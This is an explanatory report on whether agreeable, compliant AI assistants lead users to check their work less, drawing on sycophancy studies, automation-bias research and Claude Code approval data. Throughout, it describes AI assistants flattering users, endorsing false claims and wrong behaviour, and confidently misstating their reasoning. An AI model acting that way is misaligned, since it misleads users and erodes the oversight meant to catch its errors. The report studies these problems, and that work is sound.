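# Compliant AI assistants and human oversight: whether agreeable behaviour leads users to stop checking, and how to measure it

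## What compliance, oversight and automation bias mean

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly carry out whole tasks. Users are usually supposed to check the results. A compliant assistant agrees with its users, does as told and seldom objects. This makes it pleasant to work with, but may also lead users to trust it too much, check its work too little and so miss mistakes.

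Suppose an analyst at a retailer asks an assistant every Friday to merge the week's refunds into one ledger and report the total. For six weeks the assistant does this promptly and never questions an instruction. In the seventh week some refunds arrive with the currency left blank, and the analyst tells the assistant to treat the blanks as dollars. Several dozen of these refunds are in pounds because they come from British shops, which the next column of the file shows. The assistant follows the instruction and reports a total that is too low. The analyst sees a number of about the usual size, approves it and sends it to the finance director.

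During the six smooth weeks, the assistant raised no objections and, as far as anyone knows, did good work. Either could explain why the analyst approved the work, since good work alone would lead a reasonable person to check less closely. The analyst may also have been in a hurry. Attributing the approval to the assistant's compliance requires first saying what kind of compliance is meant, then separating its effect from that of the assistant's reliability.

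### Four things called compliance

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, and most research on it studies agreement with the user's opinions. Agreement is harmless when the user is right, so defining sycophancy requires some test of what the model would have answered if the user had not given an opinion. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral. It then counts agreement with a user's false claim as sycophantic and agreement with a true claim as genuine. The danger is that users mistake a repetition of their own belief for independent confirmation, which is normally a fair reason to stop checking.

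The analyst's assistant, by contrast, carried out an instruction without objecting. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy, draws on a 2021 description of this behaviour by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, who wrote of people who "satisfy the letter of your instructions regardless of long-term consequences". The user hears no explicit agreement, only silence, and how informative that silence is depends on how often the assistant would have objected to a flaw. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 instructions contain a flaw. An assistant that objects to 80 of those, and needlessly to 45 of the 900 sound ones, stays silent on 875. Only 20 of those 875 are flawed, so the chance of a flaw when the assistant is silent is about 2%, down from 10% overall. If the assistant never objects, the chance remains 10%. A user who assumes that any competent assistant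 would have objected to a flaw wrongly takes this assistant's silence as evidence that the instruction is sound.

A compliant assistant can also be one that rarely interrupts, which matters most for agents, systems that carry out many steps in a row. An agent that works for an hour without asking a question gives its user fewer occasions to check, and the user has to reconstruct the work before judging it. It isn't clear that more interruptions help, though. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a manual mode in which the user approves individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which paid testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue and the number of prompts rise together in such a session, so it is hard to say which caused the decline, but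 the steady prompts did not keep the testers alert.

Another complication with this sense is that users often choose not to be asked for approval. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder on Anthropic's usage data, reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. In data like these, trust may well be the cause of the missing approval requests and not their result. Anthropic's default settings also contribute. Since August 2026, new sessions on several plans have started in a mode where an automated check, instead of the user, reviews each action.

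The last sense is a warm manner, such as praise, thanks, encouragement or sympathy. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists expressions of empathy and helpfulness among the features of language models that affect how competent and trustworthy users think the models are. If so, warmth could raise trust without the assistant agreeing to anything. It might also make checking the assistant's work feel slightly rude, as it does with a friendly colleague, although this is a guess.

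These behaviours often occur together, but they can also occur separately. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) notes that a model can adopt a user's position without praising it, or praise it without adopting it. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) proposes, as untested hypotheses, that warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance are separate routes to sycophancy, with flattery indicating approval-seeking and hedged caution indicating conflict avoidance. Users may also react to the combination. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found that an assistant which shifted its stance towards the user's gained trust when its tone was neutral and lost trust when it was complimentary. An experiment that compares "a sycophantic assistant" with "a normal one", and changes tone and agreement together, could therefore find no effect if the two influences cancel out.

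Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, uses "compliance" to describe the person's behaviour. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, where an operator acts when the alarm sounds, from reliance, where the operator takes no precautions while the alarm is silent. In this report, "compliance" always describes the assistant, and "deference" describes a user adopting the assistant's output or view. Meyer's distinction is still useful, because the analyst who took silence for an all-clear was behaving much like an operator relying on a silent alarm.

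### Noticing and intervening

Human oversight is a person's ability to notice that an AI system has gone wrong and to correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also defines oversight as monitoring and intervening, and adds that to intervene, a person must understand that something needs doing and have the control to do it. It also requires oversight to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns people to the role and trains them. Most users of an office assistant, including the analyst, are not overseers by that standard. But they are the only people in a position to catch the error, so a definition that doesn't require assignment or training is more useful for everyday assistants.

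Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, break the ability into four conditions. The person needs causal power, meaning some action that would change the outcome, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to tell when and how to act. The person also needs self-control, which includes being able to keep paying attention, and has to want to prevent the harm. The analyst had causal power, because rejecting the total would have stopped it, but lacked knowledge of the currencies, which opening the file would have supplied.

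A person can sign off on an AI's work without noticing what is in it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, argues that users can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that call for human judgement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls approval of AI-written output without comprehension meaningless. It adds that there may be too much AI output to read long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand.

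A person who signs off may also be unable to intervene. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where nobody acts on the reviewer's objections. A reviewer with only these options cannot prevent harm, even after noticing a problem. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious failure of badly designed oversight, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

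European law addresses both human oversight and automation bias. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to detect anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. The duty is to enable people to do these things, which doesn't ensure that they will. A refund ledger also falls well outside the Act's high-risk category.

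### Automation bias and the errors that come of it

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. A standard definition, which Sterz and colleagues quote, describes people using the automated result as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they rely on the result instead of carefully gathering and assessing information themselves.

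Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error is acting on the system's wrong output. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives a clear example of each. Students sat at a simulated flight display with several gauges, and some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event that was visible on the display. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these events on average, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the display contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average.

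The analyst made an omission error, because the assistant raised no problem and the analyst saw none. It would have been a commission error if the assistant had recommended treating the blanks as dollars and the analyst had followed that advice despite the British addresses in plain view. Omission errors are the main risk with an assistant that carries out instructions silently. Sycophantic agreement is harder to classify, because the user acts on wrong output but the mistake was originally the user's.

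Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole in it, despite having the expertise to reject it. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, as when a programmer discards a correct fix because last week's fix broke something. Both are harmful, so a reviewer who rejects everything is not providing good oversight. Over-reliance doesn't prove automation bias, because the person may have had no available information that contradicted the wrong answer.

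### The irony of automation

People had trouble supervising machines long before AI assistants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and flight decks, where designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator to monitor the automation and do whatever they could not automate. The irony is that the more advanced the system is, the more may depend on the operator, who by then is poorly prepared to help because skills fade without use and people stop monitoring a process that has run acceptably for a long time. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this because, as Bainbridge observed, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same point with the phrase "Oversight degrades the overseer" in its discussion of AI agents.

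Bainbridge's argument applies even to machines that cannot be agreeable, such as a boiler controller. If compliance has an effect of its own, it adds to the effect that reliability already has on the person watching.

### The claim as a chain of three links

The claim about compliant assistants is that their behaviour raises users' trust, that users who trust an assistant more check its output less, and that less checking leads to more missed errors. Each of these steps could be true or false independently of the others.

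Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. Compliance raises trust if people using a compliant assistant report more trust, or stake more on its answers, than people using an equally accurate one that objects more readily. Without equal accuracy, the comparison can't isolate the effect of compliance. Compliance may not raise trust, since in *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) users of an assistant that backed false answers came to trust it less.

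Showing that trust reduces checking requires a record of checks, such as source files opened, tests run, figures recalculated and minutes spent. These would have to fall as trust rises, with workload and stakes held constant. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on a system to save time or effort. A user who distrusts the system but faces a deadline may therefore check no more than a trusting user with plenty of time. A correlation alone also wouldn't show whether the change in trust or the change in checking came first.

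To test the last link, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they usually have to plant them. Reviewers who check less should then miss more errors. They may not, because a check only catches an error that the checker can recognise. Gaube and colleagues treat error detection as depending on how detectable the errors are and how capable the overseer is. A reviewer who can't recognise a fault will miss it with or without the check.

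Compliance can also let errors through without this chain, because a compliant assistant may not warn the user. If the assistant had asked about the British shops, the question would have exposed the mistake however much the analyst trusted the assistant or checked its work. So even a solid finding that users of compliant assistants let more errors through would not show that the three links hold, since the missing warning could explain some or all of the difference.

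A high approval rate is the easiest number to collect, but it isn't evidence for any of the links, because the output may be good. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It takes this as a sign of reflexive clicking, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe. If 30 of 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject those 30 and approve 97%. A reviewer who rejected 30 at random would also approve 97%, but would stop only about one dangerous command on average. Users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, which could mean that they read plans more carefully or that the plans are more often not what they want. Anthropic could tell careful review from reflexive clicking only in the test where the research vendor planted one clearly dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. They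 had no code of their own at risk, so developers working on real projects may do better.

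## How agreement raises trust in the assistant

### Why assistants agree

Companies train AI assistants partly on human approval. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of two answers they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the company adjusts the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. If people choose the answer that agrees with them even slightly too often, the second model learns to score agreement highly and the assistant learns to agree. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) lists this as one of three explanations in the research. Another is that companies also train on the reactions of ordinary users, who often prefer agreement too. The third, which is more a pattern than a mechanism, is that sycophancy grows as models get larger and as companies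 train them to follow instructions.

An incident at OpenAI is consistent with the point about user reactions. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it had made the model excessively sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) recounts that OpenAI blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal that was limiting sycophancy. This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, though few outsiders could have made a better one.

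Cheng and Reshidi add a cause that requires no reward for agreement. Suppose a user expects an answer of 100 and the assistant's evidence points to 120. They would call an answer of 110 sycophantic and an answer of 130 an exaggeration. The company wants its assistant to look as reliable on, say, tax questions as on the maths tests it advertises. A reliable assistant has strong evidence, so its answers often differ a lot from what the user expected, and a weaker assistant can imitate it by exaggerating. Checking makes the weaker assistant look less reliable, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. But if the user checks every answer equally often, the company still does best with exaggeration.

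The result changes when the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones. The company then does best by shifting some answers towards what she already believes, because she is less likely to check them. This is a theorem about the company's incentives, not evidence that any company trains its assistant this way. If real companies do face these incentives, lax checking of agreeable answers is a cause of agreeable assistants as well as a possible result of them.

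### How often current assistants agree

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of models with people. The researchers gave 11 models thousands of requests for personal advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour, and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

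Naveed and Fain's more recent *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested a single small model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Without special instructions, the model gave the answer matching the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the question set. Each question had two options, so a neutral model would score about 50%. When a simulated user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer, the model finished with the right answer on 59.6% of the questions. This rose to 81.9% when its instructions put accuracy above agreement and fell to 8.7% when they put agreement first. All the versions scored 53% or 54% on ordinary knowledge questions with no user opinion attached, so the instructions changed how the model responded to pressure but left its knowledge about the same.

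The instruction to be accurate did not remove the habit entirely. When a user said "I really like" a piece of work, the accuracy-first version still gave it warmer feedback in 65% of the comparisons where the feedback differed, compared with 95% for the version with no special instructions. Larger flagship models may behave differently. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its Claude models to the next but has not disappeared.

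### How much a user should learn from agreement

Suppose a user is 70% sure of a claim and the assistant agrees with it. How much the user's confidence should rise depends on how often the assistant would have agreed if the claim were false. Bayes' rule gives the new confidence:

(0.70 × chance of agreeing if the user is right) ÷ (0.70 × chance of agreeing if the user is right + 0.30 × chance of agreeing if the user is wrong)

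An independent judge who is right 90% of the time agrees with 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A sycophantic assistant might agree with 95% of true claims and 85% of false ones.

| | Independent judge | Sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the user is right | 90% | 95% |
| Agrees when the user is wrong | 10% | 85% |
| User's confidence after agreement | 95% | 72% |
| User's confidence after disagreement | 21% | 44% |

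Agreement from the sycophantic assistant should raise the user's confidence by only about two percentage points, to 72%. A user who mistakes the assistant for the independent judge will be 95% sure. Over 1,000 such claims, the sycophantic assistant would agree with 920, of which 255 would be false, while the user would expect only about 42 false ones.

The same mistake raises trust in the assistant itself. Suppose the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to be accurate, meaning right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin toss. An accurate assistant would agree with this user 66% of the time and a coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so each agreement is slight evidence that the assistant is accurate. After it agrees on ten separate claims, the user should be about 94% sure that it is accurate.

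That conclusion holds only if the user has ruled out sycophancy. The sycophantic assistant agrees with 92% of this user's claims, so it has a 43% chance of agreeing ten times in a row. The good judge has less than a 2% chance, because the user is wrong three times in ten and a good judge would often disagree. A user who kept this in mind would find ten agreements in a row a little suspicious.

An assistant can also mislead without endorsing anything, by choosing examples that fit what the user already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that even a perfectly rational user becomes too certain if the assistant draws its examples from the user's hypothesis while the user believes they come from the world. The paper also reports an experiment in which people looked for the rule behind sets of numbers. Random examples that obeyed the true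 rule sometimes contradicted people's expectations and gave them a reason to reconsider, but the sycophantic AI's examples did not. Every example can be correct, which leaves the user no false statement to catch.

### Trials of agreeable assistants

*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a 1997 experiment on flattery by computers. B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass at Stanford University had people play a text-based guessing game with a computer that commented on each round. Some players received generic feedback, while others received praise after the researchers had told them repeatedly that it had nothing to do with their performance. Compared with the generic-feedback group, the praised players still enjoyed the game more, rated their own performance higher and judged the computer more competent. Bayes' rule can't explain this difference, because the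 praise carried no information, but people may simply think better of a machine that is nice to them.

Cheng and colleagues ran the largest modern trials, three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict from a Reddit post whose writer had been judged in the wrong by readers, then read an AI reply that either backed them or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour.

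After the live chats, people with the endorsing chatbot trusted it more, rating its competence and reliability 0.43 points higher on a scale from 0 to 7 and its integrity 0.45 points higher. They also rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale and their willingness to use it again 0.61 points higher. The effect on their opinion of themselves was larger. They rated their own behaviour 1.03 points more right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. Reading a single reply about an imagined conflict raised people's sense of being right even more, by 1.55 points in one experiment and 2.07 in the other.

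These trials compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral condition. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the instructions for the live chatbots. One chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have trusted the endorsing chatbot more because it agreed, or the other less because it scolded them. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

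Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was an ordinary assistant with no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one, by about half a point on a five-point scale (3.73 against 4.26 before adjustment). Making the ordinary assistant more sycophantic did not significantly raise trust, respect or satisfaction.

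In these trials, disagreeing with users seems to have lowered trust more than agreeing raised it. The ordinary assistant already agreed with users most of the time, which may have left little room for more agreement to raise trust. Tone may also explain the effect, since the instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as how much it agreed, and people rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful. That version made people reconsider somewhat more often. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with it and 3.6% of discussions with the ordinary one, although the overall test for a difference between the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

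In a separate study, 198 people drafted emails and revised them with feedback from one of the same four versions. An AI model graded the final emails as about equally good whichever version people used. The emails were simple, so better feedback may not have improved them much.

Bo and colleagues found a much larger effect on people's work in a smaller trial. They asked 24 students to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot, which went along with mistaken ideas, for one program and a chatbot that corrected such ideas for the other. With the correcting chatbot, students closed 49% of the gap in performance between the broken program and a fully repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot they closed only 5%, which was not distinguishable from no improvement. The students relied on both chatbots about equally often, but they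 followed bad advice more often with the sycophantic one.

The students rated the two chatbots as equally reliable and equally helpful, and 17 of the 24 noticed no difference related to sycophancy, so their worse performance with the sycophantic one doesn't prove that sycophancy makes people trust too much. The sycophantic chatbot also gave worse advice. When a question contained a misconception, an automated judge found the correcting chatbot more accurate in 68% of comparisons and the sycophantic one more accurate in 23%. The students may have done worse because of this advice, without trusting the chatbot any more. One of them told the researchers, "if I'm wrong, the [chatbot] should correct me". Users who assume this can mistake a compliant assistant's silence for a sign that they are right.

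### When agreement lowers trust

Obvious flattery can backfire. In Sun's experiment, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either took their side or kept presenting both sides. When the chatbot also complimented them, people found it less authentic if it took their side (3.55 on a seven-point scale) than if it stayed balanced (4.03). Without compliments, they found it more authentic if it took their side (4.09) than if it stayed balanced (3.71). A statistical analysis linked lower perceived authenticity to lower trust, which is weaker evidence than a direct effect on trust. Agreement also made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws in what the chatbot said. The last effect matters for oversight because looking for flaws is close to what a reviewer should be doing.

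Cheng and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern. Taking the user's side raised ratings of the AI's integrity less when the reply was also warm and human-like in style. Users may welcome praise or agreement alone but see the two together as an attempt to please.

*Flattering to Deceive* found a larger loss of trust, using an obviously sycophantic assistant. One hundred people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died, before consulting either standard ChatGPT or a version built to agree with them. They had to use the assistant for the first question but could choose whether to use it for the other two. People used the standard version and followed its answer 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the sycophantic version. The study excluded 41% of participants, including those whose sycophantic assistant had failed to be sycophantic, so the figures describe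 only an assistant that was consistently sycophantic.

The type of question may explain some of the difference. Someone who guesses a month at random is right about one time in twelve, so an excellent adviser should usually disagree. If the assistant repeatedly confirms such guesses, the user can tell that it isn't evaluating them. A user who is right 70% of the time, like the one in the calculation above, gets no such obvious clue. If so, agreement would be most misleading for people who know a fair amount about the subject but are still often wrong, as many people are at work.

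People sometimes prefer advice that goes against their own conclusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) asked 121 people which of three AI advisers they would consult about everyday dilemmas. The most popular adviser, with 40% of selections, argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite of their preferred decision. When people imagined giving the advisers new tasks, preferences shifted by about 13 percentage points from that adviser towards one that matched both their values and their decision. If this carries over to real use, people want agreement more when they are handing over work than when they are asking for advice. However, the study inferred each person's preferred decision from a questionnaire about values, so some people may already have agreed with the advice that was meant to oppose them.

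### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

Trials last minutes, and participants know they are in a study. Anthropic looked at ordinary use by analysing about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment", which it defines as a user's beliefs becoming less accurate, their value judgements moving away from the values they really hold, or their actions no longer fitting those values. Anthropic could see only the conversations, not what happened afterwards, so it measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation could lead to these outcomes.

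Anthropic filtered out purely technical conversations, such as coding help, then had its model Claude Opus 4.5 rate each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three counts. It checked these ratings against human labels. If a user with vague symptoms feared a rare disease, a reply that said many conditions share those symptoms and suggested seeing a doctor would be rated "none", while one that confirmed the user's diagnosis without caveat would be rated "severe".

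About 1 in 1,300 conversations had the potential to severely distort users' beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation, such as replying "CONFIRMED" or "EXACTLY" to speculative theories. Users generally asked for these judgements and accepted them with little resistance.

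Anthropic then ran the same analysis on conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The share was below average when there were signs that the user had acted on distorted value judgements or on Claude's scripts, for example when a user regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave favourable ratings, perhaps because they did not know the beliefs were false.

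Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say why, and changes in who leaves ratings could explain the increase. People who rate conversations are also not typical users. The ratings are a problem for any company that trains on them, because users liked many of the conversations most likely to mislead them. The study is less informative for someone reviewing an AI's work, because it filtered out most of the coding and technical help.

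### Whether more trust means less checking

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites findings by Cheng and colleagues and by Anthropic to argue that smooth, agreeable interaction weakens the scepticism that oversight depends on. That may be right, but neither study recorded whether people checked anything. Cheng and colleagues collected ratings and intentions, as did Naveed and Fain in their discussion study. Someone who rates their trust in an assistant at 4.3 out of 5 may still check its answers against the source file. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversation logs are also limited, because they record what a user types next but mostly leave out what the user believes and later decides.

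In several of these studies, participants' ratings of an assistant did not match their behaviour. Students in Bo and colleagues' study rated two chatbots the same but got very different results from them. In *Flattering to Deceive*, 16 people who never saw the correct answers followed the sycophantic assistant on all three questions, yet 15 of them said its answers were not reliable or accurate. They had no other source because the rules banned web searches and books.

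One of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues gives a more direct reason for doubt. The researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, by about half a point for competence and a full point for integrity. But its agreement influenced their view of the conflict just as much, so higher trust may not be what sways people.

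Some evidence supports the other side. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of people judging whether AI answers were true, found that those who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers. People were worse at detecting the AI's errors when its explanations recommended a verdict as well as giving information. The link between trust and acceptance is a correlation, and the paper suggests that each may increase the other.

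Agreement could also reduce checking without affecting trust in the assistant. It makes people more confident in their own view, and in the live chats that effect was about twice as large as the effect on trust, on scales of similar length. People who are already confident have little reason to check. The retail analyst could think the assistant was mediocre at bookkeeping and still not open the refund file, because the total looked right and nothing had cast doubt on it. A questionnaire about trust in the assistant would not detect this effect.

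*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) is the trial that comes closest to testing how agreement affects checking, though it varied the chatbot's warmth instead. It gave 199 people six factual questions and either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which answered three of the questions wrongly. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already held, such as trust in chatbots, which went with less checking. Some people checked regardless of the context, while others never did. Warmth seems to have led people to accept wrong answers in some way other than by reducing checking.

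No known trial changes only how much an assistant agrees, keeps its accuracy the same, and counts the errors that users miss. Bo and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of agreement, but their chatbots also differed in accuracy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, lists a quiz study that measured a suitable outcome, how well people could tell invented answers from correct ones. However, that study examined the chatbot's politeness, and a polite chatbot can still tell users they are wrong.

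## Why users check less and become worse at checking

### When a check is worth the time

Checking an assistant's work takes time, so a sensible user checks only when the expected benefit is larger than the cost. Checking pays when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output contains a flaw, q is the chance that a check would find it, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the time or effort the check takes. Suppose a check takes 4 minutes and finds 80% of flaws, and each missed flaw takes 100 minutes to repair. Checking a flawed output then saves an average of 80 minutes of repair, so checking is worthwhile when p is above 4 ÷ 80, or 5%.

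If 8% of outputs are flawed, the user should check every output. For every 100 outputs, the user spends 400 minutes checking and misses 1.6 flaws on average, which take up another 160 minutes. Without checks, all eight flaws get through and take up 800 minutes.

But the user doesn't know p and has to estimate it from experience. A user who notices only a quarter of the flaws will think that 2% of outputs are flawed, and will stop checking because 2% is below 5%. This can happen even if every check is good. Someone who checks about 310 of 1,000 outputs will find about 20 of the 80 flaws. Dividing 20 by 1,000 gives 2%, but this treats the 690 unchecked outputs as flawless. Dividing by 310 gives about 6.5%, and allowing for the flaws that the checks missed raises the estimate to the correct 8%. The error also grows over time, because a user who checks less notices fewer flaws, which makes the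 assistant seem even better.

Users discover some missed flaws later, for example when a program crashes, and can then correct the count. They may never discover others, like the retail analyst's low refund total. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them. One engineer compared their growing trust in Claude to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute, when they would "just trust that it considered all options". A driver who follows the map rarely finds out that another road would have been quicker, so almost every trip seems to confirm that the map was right.

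An assistant can also correct the user's estimate of the flaw rate by expressing doubt. Suppose it expresses doubt about 20 of every 100 outputs, and six of the eight flaws are among those 20. The chance of a flaw is then 30% when the assistant expresses doubt and 2.5% when it doesn't, so the user should check only the doubtful outputs. This takes 400 minutes in total, including the time lost to flaws that get through, compared with 560 for checking everything. If the assistant never expresses doubt, the user can't tell which outputs need attention and has no sign that the 2% estimate is too low.

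The engineers at Anthropic described habits that roughly fit the rule, although people don't do these sums. They tended to give Claude work that was low-stakes or easy to verify, and more than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. The rule also explains why a user and an employer may want different amounts of checking. If the analyst does only 20 of the 100 minutes of repair, checking saves the analyst time on average only when p is above 25%.

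### Attention during steady work

A user who intends to check may still fail to keep it up. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people watching for occasional signals miss more of them as a session goes on, and the decline often begins within the first half hour.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare, even for a reviewer who isn't tired. Suppose an odd-looking figure is four times as common in flawed ledgers as in sound ones, and a further check is worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is at least 5%. If half of all ledgers are flawed, a ledger with such a figure has an 80% chance of being flawed. If only 1% are flawed, the chance is about 4%, so the reviewer can reasonably skip the check. A reviewer who is as sharp as ever may then dismiss clues that would once have led to a discovery. As an assistant improves and errors become rarer, reviewers may catch a smaller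 share of those that remain.

Reliability can also make people complacent, so that they monitor a system less closely because it seems to be working well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant (high or low) or alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people caught substantially fewer of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

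When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently and the routine's reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from how people divided their attention when they had other work to do. Most users of an office assistant also review its output alongside other work. The routine had no conversational manner, so compliance can't explain the result. An assistant that sounds equally willing whether its work is good or bad may have a similar effect to constant reliability, but the experiment didn't test that.

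### Approval fatigue and the shortcuts of reviewers

Coding agents produce more work than their users can read and often ask permission as they go. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Approval fatigue may explain why the testers blocked fewer of Anthropic's planted commands late in a session.

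Quick approval is often reasonable for a single prompt. If 3 in 1,000 prompts are dangerous, careful reading catches 80% of those, and each one takes 100 minutes to repair, careful reading saves an average of only about 14 seconds per prompt. But if a dangerous command could destroy two weeks of work, the average saving is more than 11 minutes. Fatigued users start treating both kinds of prompt alike. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi explain this with dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic mode and a slow, deliberate one. Routine decisions favour the fast mode, and people don't easily switch to the slow one in the middle of a task. They therefore suggest reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement and letting users review related actions together.

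Users also develop shortcuts for reviewing finished work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them very experienced programmers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because they mostly gave it small tasks, and relied on reviewing the result. This review was slow because they found code they hadn't written harder to understand. One developer spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. They also had to reread the code after every fix in case the agent had changed something else.

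The researchers found four shortcuts. Some developers reviewed the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although code can pass its tests and still not work. Many skimmed the code or the agent's summary of its changes. Developers also trusted the agent on unfamiliar work, where they were least able to check it. One developer released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." That developer spent time checking, so c was high, but q may have been close to zero.

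The agents gave little indication of which parts needed attention. One developer estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and added, "It is very confident, so you don't get to know." Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This is sensible if the agents make different mistakes, but their agreement means much less if they tend to make the same ones.

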